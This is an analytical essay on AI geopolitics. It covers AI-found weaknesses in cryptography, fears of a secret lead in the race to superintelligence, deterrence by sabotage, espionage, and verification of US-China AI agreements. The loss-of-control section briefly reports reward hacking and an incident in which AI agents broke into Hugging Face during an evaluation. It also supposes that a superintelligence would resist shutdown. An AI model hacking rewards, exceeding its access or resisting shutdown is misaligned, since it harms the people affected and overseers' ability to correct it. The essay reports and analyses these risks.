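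Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained a little more in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

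The two American statements of 2 December can both be true. An attacker who can't read a message today can record it and wait for a better method. The NSA said adversaries were already doing this (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Suppose an organisation sends messages that must stay secret for ten years. If it changes its encryption at the end of 2030, the old method has to hold until the end of 2040. Changing in mid-2027 would bring that date forward to mid-2037 and give an eavesdropper three and a half fewer years of vulnerable messages to record.

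Anthropic and OpenAI moved the planned change to their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The US government had begun guarding against this danger before the AI discoveries became public, and the discoveries made that work more urgent. An executive order of 23 June had warned about foreign actors storing encrypted data until quantum computers could read it, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

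*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that Britain agreed with the American assessment. The NCSC still wanted organisations to change their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

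### Why a warning without details can alarm a rival

Network operators can replace cryptography without knowing how its weakness works, but they need to know which systems to change first, and the companies did not specify this in their statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, whom the companies or officials had briefed, advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice appeared in *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026), an article on the Chinese site China.com. The advice was a precaution and did not reveal what the researchers had broken.

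Other researchers also learned from the warning that there was something to find. In another made-up example, a foreign laboratory can use 1 point of resources to search for a weakness worth 20 points. If it puts the chance of success at 3%, the expected gain is 0.6 points, which is less than the search would use. News that two companies have succeeded separately might raise the estimate to 15% and the expected gain to 3 points. The laboratory would then start searching, even though nobody had told it where to look. The weakness loses value as networks change their encryption, so the laboratory has a reason to move quickly after such an announcement.

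Staying silent would also have had risks. Network operators would have changed their encryption more slowly, and another country's researchers might have found the same weaknesses without telling anyone. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States were also doing this research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

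For a foreign government, the most worrying detail may be that the United States learned about the weaknesses first. The NSA works to protect American messages and read foreign ones, and the discovery could help it do both. A Chinese or Russian official cannot tell whether the agency has only a mathematical result that might become useful in ten years or an attack it is already preparing to use. American assurances do little to settle the question, since the agency would have reason to deny having an attack that worked. Britain's confirmation adds little, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

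The companies could prove that they had a practical attack without publishing their method, by decrypting a random message that an outsider had encrypted. But a successful demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak, and they could not use this test to prove a weakness that does not yet lead to a practical attack. The wording of the American agencies' joint statement may have added to foreign unease. The NSA published it with an opening that praised America's long lead in advanced technology and referred to recent advances in "Super Intelligence".

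China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the companies' statement without criticism in *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) and quoted no Chinese official. Hu (2026), a reporter for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, noticed in *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* that the American agencies had written about "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. He inferred that more than one company had made a breakthrough, that there were results beyond Anthropic's published papers, and that these were probably a greater threat to current encryption.

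The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the first two inferences. The third is plausible, since the new weaknesses affect methods already in use, but nobody outside the small group with access can measure the danger. Alongside these suspicions, Hu quoted a more reassuring expert, the Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell. He understood that the weakness concerned classical cryptography and thought that attackers could not use it yet. He attributed the hurry to a wish for a wide safety margin.

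An article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (Antipov, 2026), also pointed out the agencies' refusal to identify the ciphers at risk and contrasted it with the public discussion of Anthropic's papers.

China.com reported the American discoveries alongside those of MiniMax, a Chinese company. MiniMax had announced on 22 November that an unreleased model had found unknown flaws in several cryptographic designs, according to Yicai's *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026). Some of the designs had been candidates in NIST competitions and had no known practical attack until then. MiniMax announced this ten days before the NSA's warning, so the warning cannot have prompted the work. Its published results concern candidate designs and do not show whether it has found the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

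## The race to superintelligence and the fear of a secret lead

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. As far as the public knows, nobody has built it. Some researchers expect it to come soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most such work at least as well as the most competent people. For a government that shares this expectation, a rival's hidden lead in AI could be more dangerous than a hidden missile force, because the rival could use its AI to help build better AI.

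### How a small lead could grow unseen

If AI does enough of the research on its own successors, each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart, and AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level. By the time the second laboratory reaches that level, the first will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A foreign government that checked on the leader every six months would miss five years of progress, measured the same way, between checks.

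How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work still needs people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, after a period in which outsiders saw little change.

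Outsiders also get mixed signals. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Foreign analysts know these details only because the companies disclosed them. They cannot test the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, and few can test Mythos.

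Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a rival may find it essentially impossible to detect an advance made inside a small data centre. Governments have kept such secrets before. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone described it in public. The technique lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Pruet and colleagues also imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. Navies would then make a century's worth of progress in finding submarines by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment.

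A lead in research does not immediately become a lead in weapons. Rendall and colleagues note sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A rival would therefore get some warning of new missiles or sensors, but much less of a new cyberattack, which needs no factory.

### The case for an American Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. On these assumptions, the United States must not come second, and it cannot wait for proof that China is close.

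Aschenbrenner also thought an American lead would make AI safer. If the United States were well ahead, it could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on safety during the intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

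The safety argument is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a wide margin takes more precautions. But the leader has to keep that margin and be willing to use it for safety. A public crash programme could push China to speed up, which would shrink the margin. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning it would pursue the goals its makers intended.

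The original Manhattan Project began partly because American and British leaders feared that Germany had a hidden lead and would build an atomic bomb first. They learned late in the war that German scientists had not come close.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. For the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others, its capabilities would have to jump too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene. It would also need a way to prevent nuclear retaliation, which Fearon thinks it is very unlikely to have. If both conditions held, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and its builders would have little time to learn how to control the system. If either condition failed, coming second would be much less dangerous, and the United States would have less reason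 to race.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has other priorities. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

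These priorities partly reflect Chinese companies' limited resources. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to such constraints as well as to government policy. China's current priorities are therefore only a rough guide to what it would do with more chips, since its aims could change.

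No public evidence shows that China has a secret superintelligence programme. A small one could escape notice, since Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But American data centres now use hundreds of thousands, so a hidden Chinese project of that size would need much better algorithms to overtake American laboratories. DeepSeek's R1 showed that better algorithms can save a lot of computing, but building a competitive model for less money is easier than getting far ahead of everyone else.

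Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. This evidence against a race may be getting weaker, because Chinese officials have since discussed restricting access to the country's best models, though fear of theft could explain those discussions. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but talk is weaker evidence of a race than the spending one would require.

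The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which want lighter regulation and more public support. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The companies' interest does not prove that they are insincere or wrong, just as the Air Force's interest did not during the missile gap.

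The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the winner would dominate the world would have had a strong reason to refuse.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman use game theory to explain why the two countries might still avoid a race. Each country chooses to hold back or race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

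| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so the two countries are in the position of Jervis's stag hunters.

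Many people who think a race is inevitable have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12, a made-up figure, produces one:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing whatever China does: it gets 12 rather than 10 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. It would keep racing even if it knew everything about China's programme. The disagreement is therefore about the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman assign a low value to racing alone because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

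In the trust dilemma, holding back can be a state's better choice even if it is unsure that its rival will do the same. If *q* is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*q* if it holds back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) if it races. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring that is far from perfect could still make restraint possible.

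That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If it were −100 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 93% sure that China would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman can justify a small gap between the payoffs for losing a race and taking part in one, since they think either could end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's readers may see a much larger gap between permanent Chinese domination and a race in which the United States accepts some risk.

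Katzke and Futerman show how fear of a rival could persuade a cautious government to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to develop it and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination, which the United States considers just as bad. The United States therefore builds superintelligence, despite a 10% risk to human survival.

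If the 20% comes from fear of a secret Chinese programme, better intelligence could change the decision. If a search that would find 90% of such programmes finds nothing, the suspicion falls to about 2% and the United States stops. If the search would find only 30% of them, the same result lowers the suspicion to about 15%, still above 10%, so the United States builds anyway.

### Losing, war and loss of control

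Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race. The most obvious is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. Katzke and Futerman add that the American public could lose even if the American project won. The few people controlling a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own government, and a hurried, secret project would give Congress and the courts little chance to prevent this.

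Another risk is war. Pruet and colleagues write that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it has time to adapt, but that it may prefer a risky attack now to helplessness later if they arrive abruptly. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler describes one possible attack, a nuclear explosion high above the sea that could wreck unprotected electronics hundreds of kilometres inland, including data centres, without directly injuring anyone. The attacker might gamble that the response would also avoid killing people.

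Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make leaders take similar risks. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

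The third risk is that people lose control of AI. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a capable system can find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Superintelligence with the wrong goals would be much harder to stop, and it would have reason to resist being switched off.

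A race makes losing control of superintelligence more likely by taking time and money from safety research. Secrecy increases the risk because outside researchers cannot find faults in a system they do not know about. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warned that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seemed worse. But no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so even competitors have a reason to share some safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

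### Could threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed another way to prevent a dangerous race. They argued that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The sabotage could begin with a covert cyberattack that spoils a model's training and, if that failed, escalate to a physical attack on a data centre. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

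A state can only sabotage a project it has found, and satellites would not show what a laboratory was training or how good its algorithms were. In the example of two laboratories three months apart, the rival would have to notice the acceleration, decide that it was dangerous and act within a few months. The threat of sabotage would also encourage a state to scatter, bury or disguise its data centres, making the next project harder to find.

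False alarms would also be a serious problem. In the earlier example, where one side's hedge alarmed the other, suspicious signs appeared 60% of the time when there was a programme and 10% of the time when there was not. Suppose the same rates apply to a bid for dominance, and a state puts the chance of such a bid at 10% and attacks whenever it sees the signs. It would miss 40% of real bids, and 60% of its attacks would hit a project that was not a bid. The victim of a mistaken attack would have a good reason to build its next project in secret.

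Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang addressed some of these problems. They expected states to learn about rival projects mainly through espionage, which can reveal a laboratory's plans as well as its buildings. To reduce misunderstandings, they recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and allow some AI-assisted inspection. They also wanted data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

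These measures would help most against a large project in a known place, and much less against one that made rapid progress on a modest number of chips. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined state for long, since its engineers could restore their work from copies. Physical attacks might do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore most convincing when the rival's progress is slow and visible, which is also when a secret lead is least worrying.

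### What spies can steal

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the original Manhattan Project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The second copy reassured Soviet scientists that the first was not an American trick, and the Soviet Union used the design for its first nuclear test in August 1949.

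The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questioned whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. But he agreed that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty, which may have mattered as much as the time. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He supported one in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out.

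AI may be easier to steal than a bomb. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it obtained a bomb design, but a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product. The thief still needs chips to run it, and many more to run it on a large scale. Stolen ideas may be less useful than stolen weights if progress depends mainly on computing power. Spies would also struggle to pass on researchers' sense of which experiments are worth trying.

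Successful spying makes a secret lead less likely, but Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for any country that tries to get ahead. If foreign spies can steal its work, its rivals will keep up and it will gain little from racing, but if they can't, its rivals may see an attack as their only chance. Security measures such as isolating computers and watching staff closely could also drive away talented researchers, and moving the work to one protected site would make it an easier target.

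Some spies want to prevent a monopoly. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944 because, he said, he did not want it to be "subjected to blackmail" by countries with the bomb. An engineer who feared that one country or company would control superintelligence might reason the same way. Others might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to everyone.

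Theft also destroys trust once the victim discovers it. The exposure of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made governments less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control. Pruet and colleagues point out that in future a sufficiently capable AI could work out a secret algorithm or weapon design principle for itself. The original owner might then wrongly conclude that a rival had stolen it.

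### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The players usually formed four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, which covered two years, a team chose two policies and divided its research effort among different kinds of AI. It could keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often using dice.

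The facilitators named the theft of model weights or algorithms as one of the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft could then suddenly erase the research lead, and it often surprised the victims. Cyber build-ups seemed more destabilising than open military build-ups, perhaps because teams could hide their cyber power.

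In quite a few games, the alliance that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games. When the facilitator privately asked each party to an agreement whether it would comply, usually at least one chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification.

Players often spoke about safety, and many knew the subject well. But no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. This is some reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's argument, which relies on the leader giving up some of its lead when safety requires it.

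The games are weak evidence of how often any of this would happen in reality. Their designers wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks and deliberately made AI advance faster than they themselves expected. Three facilitators who had helped create the game supplied all the observations and wrote the paper with a colleague. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, so their idea of how Chinese leaders would behave may be wrong. Players also knew when a game was about to end, whereas a government that breaks a treaty or starts a war has to deal with the consequences.

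Despite these limits, the games show how a theft can start a crisis even when the thief only wants to catch up. The leader sees its safety margin disappear and hurries to deploy, while the thief has less reason to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think states would need an agreement protecting each other's independence after one of them developed transformative AI. Without one, the runner-up could see the leader's success as a threat to its existence.

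### Could faster progress reduce the uncertainty?

In "Racing toward clarity", a chapter in the same 2025 RAND collection as Fearon's, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that racing could make relations between states more stable. In her view, the most dangerous period is the one in which nobody knows what AGI can do and each government plans for the worst. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period and let states base their decisions on what it can do. It might also give leaders better information and help them avoid miscalculation in a crisis.

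This argument has some force, because uncertainty does drive much of the fear of a secret lead. But building a technology faster does not necessarily make it easier to see. The United States had already been building missiles quickly for years when its satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites ended the missile gap. A closed laboratory that made an AI breakthrough could know it was ahead while everyone else still had to guess.

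Clarity can also be dangerous if it reveals that one side is about to win. Drexler argues that a state that believes it is losing the race, rightly or wrongly, could think its existence is at stake and take extreme measures. Uncertainty about the outcome might restrain such a state, because it could still hope to catch up. Faster progress would also leave it less time to find out whether its fear was justified.

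## Agreements between rivals who cannot inspect each other's AI

Since 2024 American and Chinese leaders have announced three short understandings about AI. Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other inspect its AI to check compliance.

### What the two governments promised

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary included the same point. They also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI, but did not name anything this ruled out.

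The 2024 wording on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. Under the 2024 wording, software could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. A leader with ten minutes to decide might have little information beyond what the software provided.

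When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a new dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

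Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump had resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A channel and a dialogue suited both leaders because these measures don't limit what a country can build. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could still help prevent disputes from escalating.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

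Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI means super intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

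China's state news agency, Xinhua, had already published its own account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". It quotes no promise about military decisions.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
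|---|---|---|
| Status | An agreement between the leaders | Something Xi said both countries should do |
| What people must control | Military decisions that involve AI | AI in general |
| Military use | The main subject | Not mentioned |

The difference may be deliberate, because Xinhua reported in the same article that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. China may still have accepted Bessent's version in private. Trump's description was looser than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

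Two days after the meeting, nobody had released a joint text on AI, as *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) noted. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent's remarks leave the meaning of three terms unclear. The first is "major". He began with "any military decisions", but then said only that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys one lorry would break a promise covering any military decision, but might not break one limited to major actions. The second is "involved". An officer who releases a thousand drones with one command is involved in launching the operation, even if software then chooses every target. An officer who approves a strike plan from Maven,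 the Pentagon's targeting system, a few seconds after it appears is also involved in the decision. The third is "SI", because it is unclear whether the leaders meant to include the cheap image-recognition software on a small drone.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The understanding is compatible with this competition because a promise about who gives the order does not require either country to slow its AI development.

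Russia made no comparable promise. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that day, and the three released a short text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text has no clause on AI. Reuters noted that the dialogue had no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

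### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

In the same week, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons, such as blinding lasers, that cause excessive suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties hold a Review Conference every few years and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

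Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either backed such negotiations or were open to them, according to the legal news site Jurist. Most governments at the conference thought that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

The United States and Russia prevented it. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It had written in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. ABC News gave the simpler explanation that both countries want more freedom to develop the technology.

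Fear of what an enemy may be building is another reason to oppose limits. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 a French defence ethics committee advised continuing research on autonomy in weapons, partly to "counter enemy development" of fully autonomous ones. A government that reasons this way will want proof of its rivals' restraint before it signs anything, and the proposals in Geneva could not easily provide that proof.

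China's position is hard to place on this scale. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it favoured a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, cannot be switched off once started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

On 21 November the conference settled on a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. That decision will require consensus, so the United States and Russia will be able to refuse again. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate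 a binding instrument immediately.

The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the states that object. Groups of states did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty might discourage the use and sale of autonomous weapons, but it would not reassure the United States about China, or Ukraine about Russia.

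### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the difficulty of inspection explains why states so rarely agree to limit weapons, although both sides would save money by arming less. If inspectors see too little, they can't tell whether a rival is complying, but if they see enough to be sure, they may also learn where its weapons are and how to destroy them. Katzke and Futerman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. When no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, each state may prefer to pay for the arms race.

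Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, an inspector searching a palace for chemical weapons would also learn its layout, which would help an air force planning to bomb it.

Negotiators can sometimes get around the problem. Under the expired New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. This worked because the inspectors only needed to know the number.

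Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Katzke and Futerman also summarise. They consider how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, the inspector has to look more closely, and the more integrated the technology is, the more unrelated secrets a close look will reveal. Agreements are most likely to succeed when the uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is little integrated with anything else.

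Their two criteria give very different results for the weapons and programmes in this rivalry:

| | Can an inspector tell what it is for? | What else would a close inspection reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Yes | Fairly little, if covers hide the warheads |
| Large data centre | It is easy to find, but its purpose is not obvious | Customers' data and commercial secrets |
| Model that finds software flaws | No, because attackers and defenders use the same skill | Unrepaired flaws in other people's software |
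| Autonomy on an attack drone | No, if it is a software setting | How the drone finds targets and resists jamming |

### A drone whose autonomy is a setting

An inspector can easily tell an armed drone from a civilian one, but would struggle to tell whether a pilot or software chooses its targets. The drone's parts give little evidence, since civilian robots use the same small computers and image-recognition software.

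An inspector who read a drone's code would also learn which shapes it looks for and how it finds its way when an enemy jams it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country's drones hit 75% of their targets, and that a rival who had studied the software could design decoys that cut this to 25%. The country would then need 3,000 drones to score the 750 hits it could previously expect from 1,000, so an inspection meant to limit weapons would give it a reason to triple their number.

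Even a country willing to accept that drawback could not prove much, because it could swap its drones' software before the inspectors arrived and again after they left. Random checks work well for things that are hard to change. If 100 of the country's 1,000 drones carried forbidden software that could not be swapped, inspectors who chose 50 drones at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100.

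Negotiators could instead write a rule about hardware, which inspectors can check without seeing any code, such as a requirement that every attack drone carry a working radio link. The Russian Molniya drones on which Ukrainian examiners found no antennas would have violated that rule. But a drone that has an antenna and can also operate without it would pass inspection. The rule would also be unpopular with armies that adopted autonomy to get past jamming.

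The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another way around the problem in 2013. Armed forces would record the data behind each attack, including the operator's command, and keep the recording secret. They would give inspectors only its cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for that one recording and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it, without learning about any other attack. But a state could leave some drones out of the system, or fake the operator's command by having a soldier press a button that did nothing. Inspectors also could not tell from the recording whether the operator had thought about the target or just accepted the software's choice.

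### What rivals could check or share instead

Some measures, many of which diplomats call confidence-building measures, reveal less than an inspection but also prove less. Shoker and colleagues held a workshop with AI companies, academics and others to look for ones that suit general-purpose AI models. Such measures are often voluntary, and governments can start small and adapt them as the technology changes.

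Large computing sites are the easiest to watch. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need a huge data centre, which satellites can see without anyone's permission. A treaty that relied on satellite images would reveal only what rivals could already photograph. It could ease the fear that a rival was secretly training AI on an enormous scale, but it would do less about smaller hidden sites. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many places, would make control harder. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so that each method could cover gaps in the others.

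Katzke and Futerman accept that limits on military AI in general are unlikely to work, because military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and will be in use everywhere. They think superintelligence is different as long as nobody has built it, since no hospital or army yet depends on it. This was easier to argue in December 2024, when they wrote. By 2026 Maven was running on a version of Claude, which companies also use for ordinary work. If superintelligence comes from the next versions of products like these, inspectors will find it hard to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business. As a simple precaution, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

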